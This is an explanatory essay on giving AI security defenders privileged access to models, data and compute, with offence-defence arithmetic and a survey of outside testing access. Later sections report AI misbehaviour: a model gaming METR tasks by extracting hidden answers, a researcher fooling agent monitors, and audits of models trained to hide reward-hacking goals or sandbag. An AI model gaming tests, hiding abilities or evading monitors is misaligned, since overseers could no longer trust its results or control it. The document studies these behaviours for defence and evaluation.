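# Privileged access for AI defenders: whether it keeps them ahead of malicious actors, and what happens when an insider changes sides

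## The argument for privileged access and the terms it uses

Privileged access is access to information, AI models or computing power that some people have and the public does not. In AI safety and security, the people who ask for it are mostly defenders, meaning anyone who uses such access to prevent harm, such as safety researchers, outside testers, software maintainers and security teams. They want it before it reaches malicious actors, meaning people, groups or states that would use it to cause harm. The knowledge and tools involved are very often "dual use", meaning they serve both protection and attack. For example, a program that finds the weak spot in a bank's software is as useful to a thief as to the bank.

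The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes criminal and state-associated groups already using AI tools in cyber operations. It also describes several companies adding safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

The case for giving defenders something that others do not get rests on five premises:

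1. Protective work needs information, models or computing power that outsiders lack.
2. People who mean well outnumber and outspend people who do not.
3. Whoever grants the access can confine it to well-meaning people for a useful time.
4. Those people can turn the time into protection.
5. The people admitted stay on the defenders' side.

OpenAI's April 2026 action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, contains versions of the last three. OpenAI calls the current lead temporary, wants to make it lasting before malicious actors catch up, and treats compromised insiders as seriously as outside intruders.

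The "useful time" in the third premise is the head start, which is the time between defenders getting a capability and malicious actors getting an equivalent one. Differential access is a policy of giving defenders a capability earlier than everyone else, or with fewer restrictions.

### Findings, data, models and computing power

The first premise covers four things, which differ in how much control a developer keeps after sharing them. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains most of the difference. An AI model is a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on, but it is also a tool that people can use without holding the file. Once the file is shared, the developer cannot take it back or stop the recipient from sharing it further. If the developer instead lets people use the model over the internet, it can require a login, watch what users do and shut out anyone who breaks the rules.

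| Privileged thing | What a defender does with it | Can the giver take it back? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Findings, such as a report of an unrepaired flaw | Repairs the flaw, or watches for attacks on it | No |
| Training data, the material from which a model learned | Checks what the model could have learned, or trains a defensive model | Not once someone has a copy |
| Models and their weights (the numbers that training produces) | Searches for flaws, tests safeguards | Yes for use through a service, no for a downloaded file |
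| Computing power | Runs bigger searches and longer tests | Yes, though the results stay with the user |

People who find software flaws usually follow coordinated disclosure, telling the product's maker first and the public later, commonly after 90 days. Delaying the release of information in this way works much better than trying to release only the harmless part. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its makers worried about offensive output. Users either got no text or found substitute code online and could use the full chatbot.

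Sharing training data can be riskier than it seems, because someone who also has the training code can retrain the model without the safety measures.

Users reach a closed model only through its developer's service, while anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and run it. A tester with black-box access can only ask the model questions and read its answers. White-box access includes the weights and internal workings. A developer can offer some of the benefit of white-box access without handing over the weights. Shevlane suggests letting academics run tests on a private model's internal workings and receive only the results.

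Computing power makes everything else in the table more valuable. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that it helps both in training stronger models and in getting better results on complex cyber tasks. Academics have limited computing power, which *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) treats as a threat to outside scrutiny of AI. The paper recommends standard rules for granting researchers access to developers' systems.

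### One company and the five premises

Suppose a company finds that its new model is very good at discovering vulnerabilities, the software flaws that allow an attack. Many of them are zero-days, which the software's maker has not yet had the chance to fix. The model can also write exploits, working code that uses a flaw. This is similar to a real case, *Project Glasswing* (2026), in which Anthropic gave a model called Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders and kept it from general release.

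Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most concerned in testing by the model's ability to turn flaws into complete chains of attack. The research group Epoch AI points out that an attacker needs both to find a weakness and to build something that uses it. Anthropic probably couldn't release only the flaw-finding ability, because defenders want proof that a reported flaw is real, and a working exploit is very good proof. For this reason, OpenAI trained the model it introduced in November 2026, in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, both to find exploitable vulnerabilities and to validate them.

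The company's remaining options are to release the model to everyone, to selected defenders, or to nobody. Only the case for selected defenders depends on all five premises.

If defenders could find the same flaws with tools already on sale, the company would have nothing scarce to ration, and selecting users would only add paperwork. This is already true of some protective work. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's Greg Brockman describes pointing a publicly available model at a personal website. It reported 13 issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour. But the site was simple, and many of the problems were bad settings. Anthropic's restricted model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for being unusually secure. The first premise is much more plausible for that kind of work.

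Most people would grant the second premise, but it supports the argument less than one might expect. *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety*, published by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, accepts that by far most people are on the defence side, but adds that an attacker needs to find one vulnerability while defenders need to find them all. The argument therefore has to compare the two sides by the offence-defence balance rather than by headcount. This balance is how much an attacker must spend to succeed, compared with what a defender must spend to prevent it.

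Taken alone, the second premise also supports releasing the model to everyone. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg used it that way in a July 2024 essay, arguing, as TIME reported, that if everyone has similar models, governments and institutions with more computing power can check bad actors with less. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a US policy specialist, answered that not all large actors are benevolent. If Chaudhry is right and the main attacker is a hostile state with its own laboratories, public release gives a strong opponent the model sooner. Selective release still helps, but for less time, because that state can build an equivalent.

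The company can keep the capability exclusive to selected users only until someone steals it, a customer shares a login, or another developer trains an equally good model. The last of these requires no wrongdoing and is already happening. OpenAI began limiting its cyber capabilities to trusted defenders early in 2026, and by August, Brockman wrote, various companies had released open-weight models only a few months behind the frontier. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October, calls the present period a "defender's window", a limited opportunity to equip defenders before offensive capabilities become widely available. If that window had already closed, restricting access would deprive honest people outside the selected group and hardly anyone else. Public release would then be better than selective access, and withholding the model from everyone would be the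 worst option.

A head start of a few months helps only if defenders can get fixes installed before it ends. Say the head start is six months, and defenders spend three of those finding flaws and writing fixes. If users then take two months to install the fixes, they are protected a month before attackers get an equivalent model. If users take five months, attackers have two months to use that model against unprotected machines. The time between a fix becoming visible and users installing it is called the patch gap. This period is also dangerous because attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was.

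Software is still a favourable case. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that programmers can often write a patch within weeks, that the patch fully removes the flaw, and that automatic updates can distribute it. Biological threats may have no comparable fix; there is still no vaccine for HIV. If the company's model designed viruses instead of finding bugs, six months of early access might protect almost nobody, and it would be sensible to release the model to no one. Even in software, the fourth premise requires more than giving defenders access. Writers in Lawfare complain that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has offered a concrete strategy for turning access into protection for the organisations that need it most.

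The fifth premise concerns insiders, the people who hold privileged access legitimately. An insider defects by using that access against the purpose for which the company gave it. Insiders have defected before, and a single defector can be enough to do harm. How much the company loses depends on what it handed over. If it gave the insider a login, it can cancel the login and lose only what the insider has already extracted. But it cannot recall a copied list of unrepaired flaws in widely used software, and whoever buys that list does not have to search for the flaws. A company that doubts the people it admits can admit fewer of them and give each less, rather than go back to releasing nothing, but repairs will then be slower.

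### How the idea developed

Shevlane and Dafoe note that older fields handle this question differently. Researchers who discover software vulnerabilities tend to publish them after warning the vendor, while people in biosecurity, cryptography and nuclear security are more secretive. OpenAI set off the debate about publishing AI models in February 2019 with GPT-2, a text-generating model. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI cited the risk of deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, released only a much smaller version, and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a phrase from computer security. It released larger versions in stages and gave selected partners early access to the largest. Restricting access had mixed results. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, some of which chose not to release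 their own large versions. Two master's students at Brown University published theirs to show how easy replication was. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse and conceded that motivated actors can replicate such models without any release. The delay seems to have done little harm, but it is hard to say whether it prevented any.

In 2022 Shevlane generalised the idea as "structured access", in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers and controls what each user can do with it, as OpenAI was doing with GPT-3. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* introduced "differential access" in 2025. It proposes promoting low-risk capabilities widely, managing access to medium-risk ones, and denying the riskiest to all but a few defenders. In 2026 the leading companies put versions of this into practice. Anthropic restricted its model in April and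 released a public version with safeguards less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), while a small group of defenders got a version with some safeguards lifted. Later in June OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol to a vetted few at the US government's request, according to Mascellino's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access* (2026). OpenAI had argued in April against limiting such systems to a very small number of approved partners. In November it nonetheless first released GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers, according to Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (2026). Companies also gain power over defenders by choosing among them, the theme of Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

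### The order of the decisions

Anyone granting privileged access, or judging whether it works, does best to start by comparing defenders with malicious actors to see what defenders lack that access could supply. The next step is to decide what access the protective work requires, which is often less than people ask for. After that, they need to decide which findings to publish, share privately or withhold, and whom to admit and on what terms. They can then consider how long the defenders' head start will last and how many repairs defenders can complete before it ends. The defecting insider comes last because the damage depends on all the earlier choices, but limits on what an insider can take have to be in place before anyone logs in.

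## Comparing defenders and attackers: numbers, resources and what each needs to succeed

Defenders outnumber attackers but may still be at a disadvantage, because one missed flaw can be enough for an attacker to succeed. Nearly all the theory and measurement on this question is about software, where defenders' size should help them most.

### What favours each side

Defenders benefit from their numbers mainly because they can share what they learn. As Lohn explains in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), almost everyone with a computer has to defend it, and a security company that recognises an attack on one customer can warn all the others, often automatically. These customers also pay for a large security industry.

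Defenders have more computing power too, as Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, notes in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026). They are also freer to use it. A company can scan a gigabyte of its own software for flaws on its own machines, but an intruder inside its network cannot run a big model there, or send the gigabyte out, without risking detection. This freedom is an advantage only inside the network, because attackers can download open-source code and search it on their own machines.

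Defenders also control their own systems. They have the source code, decide which machines connect to the internet, and can test a program before attackers see it. In practice, they often know their systems less well than this suggests. Lohn quotes Rob Joyce, who led hacking operations at the US National Security Agency, as saying that his team took the time to know a network better than the people who designed and secured it.

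The law also favors defenders, who can hire, buy and cooperate openly, while attackers risk arrest, sanctions or retaliation. These risks deter criminals much less when their own government protects them.

Attackers, for their part, can fail many times and try again. A failure costs them little unless it exposes their tools. Suppose a break-in has three steps and each has an even chance of going unnoticed. A single attempt works one time in eight, but at least one of twenty independent attempts works with a probability of 93%. (Real attempts are rarely independent, since an alarm at the first can stop the other nineteen.)

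Attackers also don't have to keep any systems running. A hospital cannot restart its machines whenever a fix arrives, and a bad fix can be worse than the flaw. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights. Attackers choose the target, the time and the goal, so a ransomware gang can look for the hospital with the worst defences.

### How the balance changes with effort

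The offence-defence balance compares attackers and defenders by cost. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defender who spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, object that using a single ratio assumes it stays the same at every level of spending. A wall along a whole border gives far more than twice the protection of a wall along half of it, because an army can walk round the shorter wall.

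Their model of software flaws works the same way. Say a program has N flaws. Attackers find a share *a* of them, which is N·a flaws. Over the same period defenders find and fix a share *d*. If the two searches are independent, the attackers' flaws are no more likely than any others to be among those fixed, so a fraction 1 − d of them still work. The number of flaws attackers can use is therefore

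N · a · (1 − d).

Now suppose better tools let both sides find the same share, *x*. The result becomes N·x·(1 − x). With 1,000 flaws:

- At x = 0.1, attackers find 100 flaws. Defenders have fixed 10 of those, which leaves 90.
- At x = 0.5, attackers find 500 and defenders have fixed half of them, which leaves 250.
- At x = 0.9, attackers find 900 and defenders have fixed 810 of them, which leaves 90 again.

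The danger rises until x = 0.5 and then falls, because x(1 − x) equals ¼ − (x − ½)², which is largest at x = 0.5. When x is small, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so extra searching gives attackers more flaws that defenders have missed. When x is large, defenders have found so many flaws that attackers find few new ones.

Whether it is safe to give everyone a better model therefore depends on the starting value of *x*. Raising *x* from 0.1 to 0.5 nearly triples the number of usable flaws, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts that number by almost two-thirds. Nobody can count undiscovered flaws, so nobody knows *x* for real software, but the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD suggests that defenders had not come close to finding everything.

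Giving the better model only to defenders is safer than releasing it publicly at every point on the curve, as long as it raises the share of flaws they find by as much as a public release would. If a head start raises defenders' share from 0.1 to 0.5 while attackers stay at 0.1, the number of usable flaws falls from 90 to 50. If a public release raises both shares to 0.5, the number rises to 250.

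Defenders also benefit from putting in more effort than attackers. If they always put in five times as much, the number of usable flaws peaks at 50 rather than 250, and defenders have found every flaw by the time attackers could find a fifth of them. These figures rely on the generous assumption that each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last until none remain.

### Why 50 flaws are still too many

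Suppose attackers eventually get a good model too and find half the flaws, but defenders have used their head start to fix nine in ten. Then a = 0.5 and d = 0.9, so attackers can expect to have 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 50 flaws they can exploit, even though defenders have done very well by most standards. To reduce that to one, defenders would have to fix 998 of the 1,000.

The same formula shows how little effort an attacker needs to expect to find one usable flaw. The table is based on one unit of effort for each flaw found and none for fixing it.

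| Flaws defenders have fixed, of 1,000 | Flaws an attacker must find to expect one that works | Defenders' effort for each unit of attackers' effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 2 | 250 |
| 900 | 10 | 90 |
| 990 | 100 | 9.9 |
| 999 | 1,000 | about 1 |

Defenders who have fixed 900 flaws have done 90 times as much work as an attacker who needs only ten. Defenders can therefore have far more people and money than attackers and still leave them a flaw to exploit. The defenders' advantage in resources becomes decisive only when they have fixed almost every flaw, as in the rows near the bottom of the table.

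In a larger example from Lohn, a superior defending AI finds and blocks a million likely weaknesses and methods of attack, while an inferior attacking AI finds a thousand. If the defender missed even one of those thousand, the attacker has something to try. If the searches are independent and defenders have blocked 99.9% of all there is to find, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the attacker's thousand still works.

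Even with a usable flaw, most serious attacks still have to get past firewalls, antivirus software and people watching for odd behaviour, and may need several flaws in a row. Some flaws are enough on their own, such as Heartbleed, which let attackers read other users' private information on affected websites. Fifty flaws may lead to a few successful attacks or to thousands, depending on where they are.

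The model assumes that attackers' and defenders' searches are independent, a simplification that matters a lot for access decisions. Lohn points out that if the better AI finds everything the weaker one does and more, an attacker using the weaker one gets no usable flaws, so the 50 in the example above would fall to zero. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimised tools may well overlap more in what they find than human searchers do, which would favour defenders. They also cite evidence from the human era, which they call inconclusive, that attackers seldom rediscover the flaws defenders find. If AI searches do overlap more, giving defenders a model before attackers get it is very valuable.

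The other simplification is that nobody adds new flaws. AI is speeding up programming, so there is more code to defend. If the number of flaws triples while both shares stay the same, the 50 become 150. Defenders reach the safe end of the curve only if they find flaws faster than human programmers and AI create them.

### A contest between attacking and defending AI

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested AI defenders against AI attackers in a game on the hacking-practice platform Hack The Box. Two teams receive identical vulnerable Linux machines, and each team has 15 minutes to defend its own machine and attack the other's. Each team had one AI agent for defense and another for attack, all running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had full administrator control of its machine, while the attacking agent had only its target's network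 address. The 23 matches produced 46 team results.

Defenders fixed at least one flaw in 25 of the 46 cases (54.3%), while attackers got into the opposing machine in 13 (28.3%), a statistically significant difference (p = 0.019). But defending agents often disrupted services by changing settings that had nothing wrong with them, such as those for remote login. They fixed a flaw and kept everything running in only 11 cases (23.9%), and in seven of those (15.2% of all cases) they also kept the attacker out. Neither of these two rates differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%.

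The result looks like near-parity, but 46 cases are too few to establish it. On the strictest measure, the data fit anything from a defenders' lead of about 4 percentage points to an attackers' lead of about 30. The short time limit probably held attackers back, since only one team took full control of its opponent's machine. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, and Claude Sonnet 4 is far behind today's models. Some of the researchers also work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software they tested and recommend. The percentages are less informative than the reason for the defenders' collapse, which is that fixing a flaw was much easier than fixing it without breaking something. Outside a game, defenders nearly always have to avoid breaking things too.

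Lohn goes through nine arguments for each side and concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI will favour offence or defence. AI will create more software to protect, some of it with AI components that are easy to fool. It could also do the dull work of checking code and settings that people never get round to. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where Lohn works, says in its summary that defenders could gain more than attackers if AI does such work reliably and defenders keep up with new discoveries. It calls this "far from guaranteed". Lohn describes the individual assessments as preliminary, and they predate the restricted releases of 2026. Still, the conclusion fits both the model and the contest, in which the winner depended on how much defenders had covered and on what counted as success.

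### The case for giving everyone the same models

The main alternative to privileged access is the policy Zuckerberg defended in the 2024 essay: give everyone similar models and let the larger, better-equipped side win. The formula partly supports this. If both sides have the same model and defenders run it on five times as much hardware, defenders get through the list of flaws first, and each improvement in the model lets them finish sooner.

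Zuckerberg went further in an August 2026 essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. Axios' *Zuckerberg* quotes him as being more worried about centralisation than about any of the specific risks others raise. He argues that putting the technology "in everybody's hands" empowers individuals and provides checks and balances, and that delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign models race ahead. On this view, even a perfectly run system of selective access would have a serious drawback, because someone must decide who gets access.

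Saxe argues in more detail about security that better tools add little for skilled attackers, who can already break into almost any organisation with traditional methods. Defenders are losing and have every reason to adopt the tools quickly. Attackers can also take open-weight models, which Saxe puts only a few months behind closed ones, remove the safety training and train them for hacking. They are unlikely to rely on closed models, where the developer can monitor them and cut off their access. On this account, restricting a closed model mostly keeps it from defenders.

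Suppose that under selective release, attackers find 10% of flaws and the chosen defenders fix 30%. Out of 1,000 flaws, attackers can then use 70. Public release raises the share attackers find to 50%, but so many more people are searching that defenders fix 90%. That leaves attackers 50 usable flaws, so public release is safer. If defenders fix only 80%, attackers have 100 usable flaws and selective release is safer. Public release helps when it reduces the unfixed share by a larger factor than it increases the share attackers find. Saxe is in effect betting that it would increase the attackers' share only slightly, because they already have good models.

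Saxe proposes making closed models widely available, though not on identical terms for everybody, with monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response. Saxe also wants more American open-weight models released. Saxe concedes that these would give attackers more unmonitored capability, but thinks democracies would face a bigger danger if they ran their computers on models that China controls.

Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future calls Mark Zuckerberg "annoyingly out of touch" but agrees with him about open-source AI, according to *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026). Lane thinks shared access is important for protecting things like voting systems and benefits infrastructure, though not if everyone ends up depending on Meta's models.

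### Objections to equal access

The evidence that wide access has done little harm so far is weaker than it looks. Saxe points out that AI tools for deceiving people have been available for years without transforming attackers' operations, and that threat reports mostly show AI improving existing tactics. But finding flaws and writing exploits takes different skills from deceiving people, and Anthropic restricted its strongest model for that technical work for part of the period. We would also expect a lack of disasters if restriction were working.

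Zuckerberg's argument is still open to Chaudhry's reply that the larger side may not be well-meaning. Publishing a model's weights also gives the model to foreign competitors immediately, which fits poorly with the worry about losing a month.

Meta has a commercial interest here, and its position has changed. In July 2025, Zuckerberg cited the risks of superintelligence as a reason for caution about open-sourcing models (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*). Fortune (2026) suggests that Meta's return to open models in August 2026 may have been an attempt to regain momentum after its models fell short of its rivals'. The open model Meta released that month, Muse Glimmer, was trained using a larger proprietary one, so the public got the weaker of the two. Meta promised to open a version of the larger model within weeks. This doesn't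 refute the argument, but it is a reason to judge the policy by what a company releases.

Chan and Ortutay report that Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, pointed to at least three recent occasions on which AI models, including one of Meta's, hacked other companies. He asked how anyone could control something far more capable. If models can attack without a malicious owner, comparing the number of good and bad people misses some of the danger. This is also a reason against selective access, though fewer users means fewer chances for such an accident.

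#### Biology

Someone who accepts equal access for software still has good reason to make an exception for biology. The danger from software flaws falls at high levels of effort because fixed flaws are harmless and the total number is finite, so defenders can fix nearly all of them. Neither condition holds reliably for disease. A virus may have no equivalent of a patch, as with HIV, and someone designing viruses isn't limited to a fixed list that defenders can work through.

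Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, but they do examine missiles fired at a ship, a case in which defenders probably cannot cover everything. If each interceptor has an even chance of stopping its missile, and every missile that gets through hits, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce five hits on average, and a thousand against a thousand produce 500. With five interceptors per missile, about 31 of the thousand still hit. Having more interceptors than the attacker has missiles helps, but increasing both in proportion always leads to more hits. If biology is closer to missiles than to software, giving everyone ever stronger models for designing pathogens will not eventually make defenders safe.

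Within biology, the exemption needs to restrict only models and data that make it much easier to create or strengthen a pathogen. It can leave open the models of cells and proteins that Meta praises for helping scientists design drugs, since drugs are part of the defence.

#### Small organisations

Equal access to a model also does not protect organisations equally. Small organisations cannot afford large security teams or the most talented people, as Lohn notes, yet they make up much of the critical infrastructure and can give attackers a way into bigger targets. In a hypothetical example, a bank and a small clinic each have 1,000 flaws in their systems. Before a new model's public release, attackers find 10% of the flaws, the bank has fixed half of its own and the clinic a fifth, which leaves 50 usable flaws at the bank and 80 at the clinic. After the release, attackers find half. The bank's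 security team uses the model to fix 95%, while the clinic, with no staff to spare, fixes only 30%. The bank now has 25 usable flaws and the clinic has 350, so attackers, who choose their targets, will go to the clinic.

Giving defenders as a group more computing power doesn't help the clinic either, unless someone uses it to protect the clinic. Axios describes Zuckerberg's plan as offering everyone free or affordable tools and auctioning computing power for the paid versions. A ransomware gang could bid too, and it may have more money than a clinic.

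Lohn thinks small organisations could gain the most from AI because they have so little expertise now. If expert-level AI became widely available, they could become harder targets than large companies, since they have fewer systems to protect. Much of what they need is also fairly basic. Saxe lists exposed administrator pages, missing two-step logins and outdated software with known flaws among the weaknesses that let attackers into most networks. One widely used US security standard is almost 500 pages long, and an AI that could work through it reliably would be a great help.

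But an AI agent defending a clinic would have to be reliable without supervision. The defending agents in the 2025 contest broke services while fixing flaws and sometimes needed a person to intervene. Today's models are much better, but a clinic that cannot tell whether a change is safe may still sensibly refuse to give one access to its patient records. Selective access leaves the clinic with the same problem, because the selected defenders are mostly large organisations and the clinic benefits only once it has installed the fixes they write. The clinic needs someone to run the model and check its work, and neither policy provides that person.

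## Deciding what access safety research and testing need

Unlike the clinic, safety researchers and outside testers have people who can run a model, but they often lack access to the model, its developer's records or enough computing power. How much of each they need depends on what they want to find out. They need only an account to test whether a chatbot will help a customer break into a bank, but they need the developer's cooperation to test whether it could help with its safeguards off.

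### What each kind of access adds

| Access | Question it lets a tester answer | What the developer risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public service | What does the product do for an ordinary user? | Nothing new |
| Version without safeguards | What could the model do if someone got past the safeguards? | A dishonest tester gets a tool for attacks |
| Written reasoning and internal states | Why did the model act as it did, and can it tell a test from real use? | Clues to how the model is built |
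| Weights, or permission to retrain the model | What could the model do after further training? | Theft of the model, if the file leaves the developer's servers |
| Training data and company records | Where did a behaviour come from, and did the company report its own tests fairly? | Trade secrets and known weak points |
| Staff and internal systems | Does the company do what its documents describe? | Much of what an employee can see |

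*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats the ability to question a system and read its answers as the minimum for an informative audit. But when the public service refuses a request, testers can't tell whether the model is unable to help or its safeguards blocked the answer. They can find out by testing a version without safeguards, and comparing the two versions shows how much difference the safeguards make. The version without safeguards is also easy to abuse. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a malicious tester who uses it to carry out a cyberattack. Security professionals get access to similar versions through the companies' access programmes.

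Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it can help a tester distinguish a real limit from a disguised refusal. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, received the raw reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a version of the model without safeguards. It wanted to estimate the length of the software tasks that the model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

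METR considered none of these figures robust. Instead, it relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI shared to judge that the model was not significantly ahead of the state of the art. A test with fewer loopholes might have produced a robust estimate, but deeper access to the model probably wouldn't have.

Internal states are the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer. Researchers can train a "probe", a small program that reads these numbers, to guess whether the model is being tested or is in real use. According to *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026), if the probe keeps doing better than chance, the model has the information it would need to behave well only in tests. This is a weaker finding than catching a model doing so, but researchers could not establish it from good behaviour in tests alone, however many tests they ran.

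A tester with access to a model's weights can retrain the model and see what abilities emerge. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways of testing a model directly, from ordinary test questions to retraining. None of them requires the developer to hand over the weights file, and having the file adds only the ability to copy it.

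Access to training data and records is separate from access to the weights, because someone who has the weights still cannot see what the company trained the model on or which internal tests went badly. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work, and in March 2026 METR found that the report mostly represented its evidence clearly. In May, METR judged that another Anthropic report, on the risks of AI that speeds up AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that a staff survey had too few respondents and asked overly coarse questions, flaws that nobody can find by questioning the model.

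Some facts are not in the records either. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a METR researcher's work inside Anthropic, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so current models would have great difficulty doing the same. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring and also found new vulnerabilities.

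### Experiments with hidden goals and abilities

The case for deep access seems strongest for models that hide something. Researchers have tested this by planting a secret in a model and asking other people or AI agents to find it.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to practice "reward hacking", which means gaming the scores used in training instead of doing what the scores were meant to encourage, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for, and three found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The 2025 paper also introduced a technique that asks the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply. In that role, a model may reveal things it has learned to hide as an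 assistant.

Three of the four teams uncovered the concealed objective, which shows that people can do it. But four teams with different members are too few to show which kind of access makes the difference, and the same teams can't repeat the game because they already know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues avoided both problems by replacing the human teams with an AI investigator. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, in copies of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, which made 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and a run succeeded if at least one was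 right.

| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes many openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| The same, with the target writing the user's messages | 53.2% |
| The same, with the first words of the target's answer fixed in advance | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a tool that changes internal states to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

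The three best tools were all black-box. The honesty tool made audits worse because models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on them. On the models easiest to audit, the five white-box tools, including the honesty tool, still raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but they helped little or not at all on the rest. On the hardest models, no tool of either kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

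One of the white-box successes shows why white-box tools should be compared with black-box ones. In a model that opposed AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting. It found the behaviour in 8 runs with a white-box tool that translates internal states into recognisable topics, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. Without the black-box results, the improvement from 1 to 8 would look like a good argument for white-box access.

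Internal access may still be useful despite these results. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is well behind today's models and often had the right evidence but failed to see what it meant. A better investigator might get more from the same tools. The planted behaviours also came from narrow extra training, and real ones may be more diffuse. Still, the results suggest that testers could start with a modest request for more control over the text than an ordinary chat window offers. The successful tools need that control, and a developer can provide it without revealing anything about the model's internals.

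*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability, rather than a goal, by deliberately doing worse on a test than it could. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify them using prompts, transcripts and probes of internal states. It classified one model correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three honest ones. It then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Guessing would get two or three right on average.

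Training was much better at restoring sandbagging models' full performance, and a single correct demonstration of the test was enough to do this for every one of them. Training sometimes improved the honest models too, which is why it was a poor way to tell the two apart. Someone deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release needs to know what it can do at its best, but may not need to know whether it was hiding anything. They therefore have good reason to ask for permission to train it.

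This encouraging result may not carry over to a model that hides its abilities for its own reasons. The team trained its models directly to underperform, and Taylor and colleagues warn that such models may be easier to restore to full performance. The experiment also cannot give reliable detection rates, because it used only ten models, including a practice round, and one team of investigators.

### What outside testers receive

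When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper in early 2024, developers of leading closed models gave outside auditors only black-box access and limited documentation, as far as the public knew. They argue that a model has too many possible inputs to cover by asking questions, and that testers with black-box access cannot examine a safety filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test can also fix the model's answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

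Since then, testers have gained a lot of information but little access to models' internals. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning, along with non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. Neither this list nor the one for GPT-5.6 Sol includes weights or internal states. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access to closed models.

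Testing time varies widely. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had a week. They say that testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers now get days instead of weeks. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and its usage limits cut their tests short.

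Suppose a connection allows 2,000 attempts a day, shared equally by four testers. Each tester gets 2,500 attempts in five days and 10,000 in twenty. If the model does something dangerous once in 5,000 attempts, a tester with five days has a 39% chance of seeing it, and one with twenty days has an 86% chance. A company that can't spare the extra days can partly make up for it by showing testers the probability the model gives to each possible next word. Testers can then estimate how likely some rare outcomes are without waiting for them to occur.

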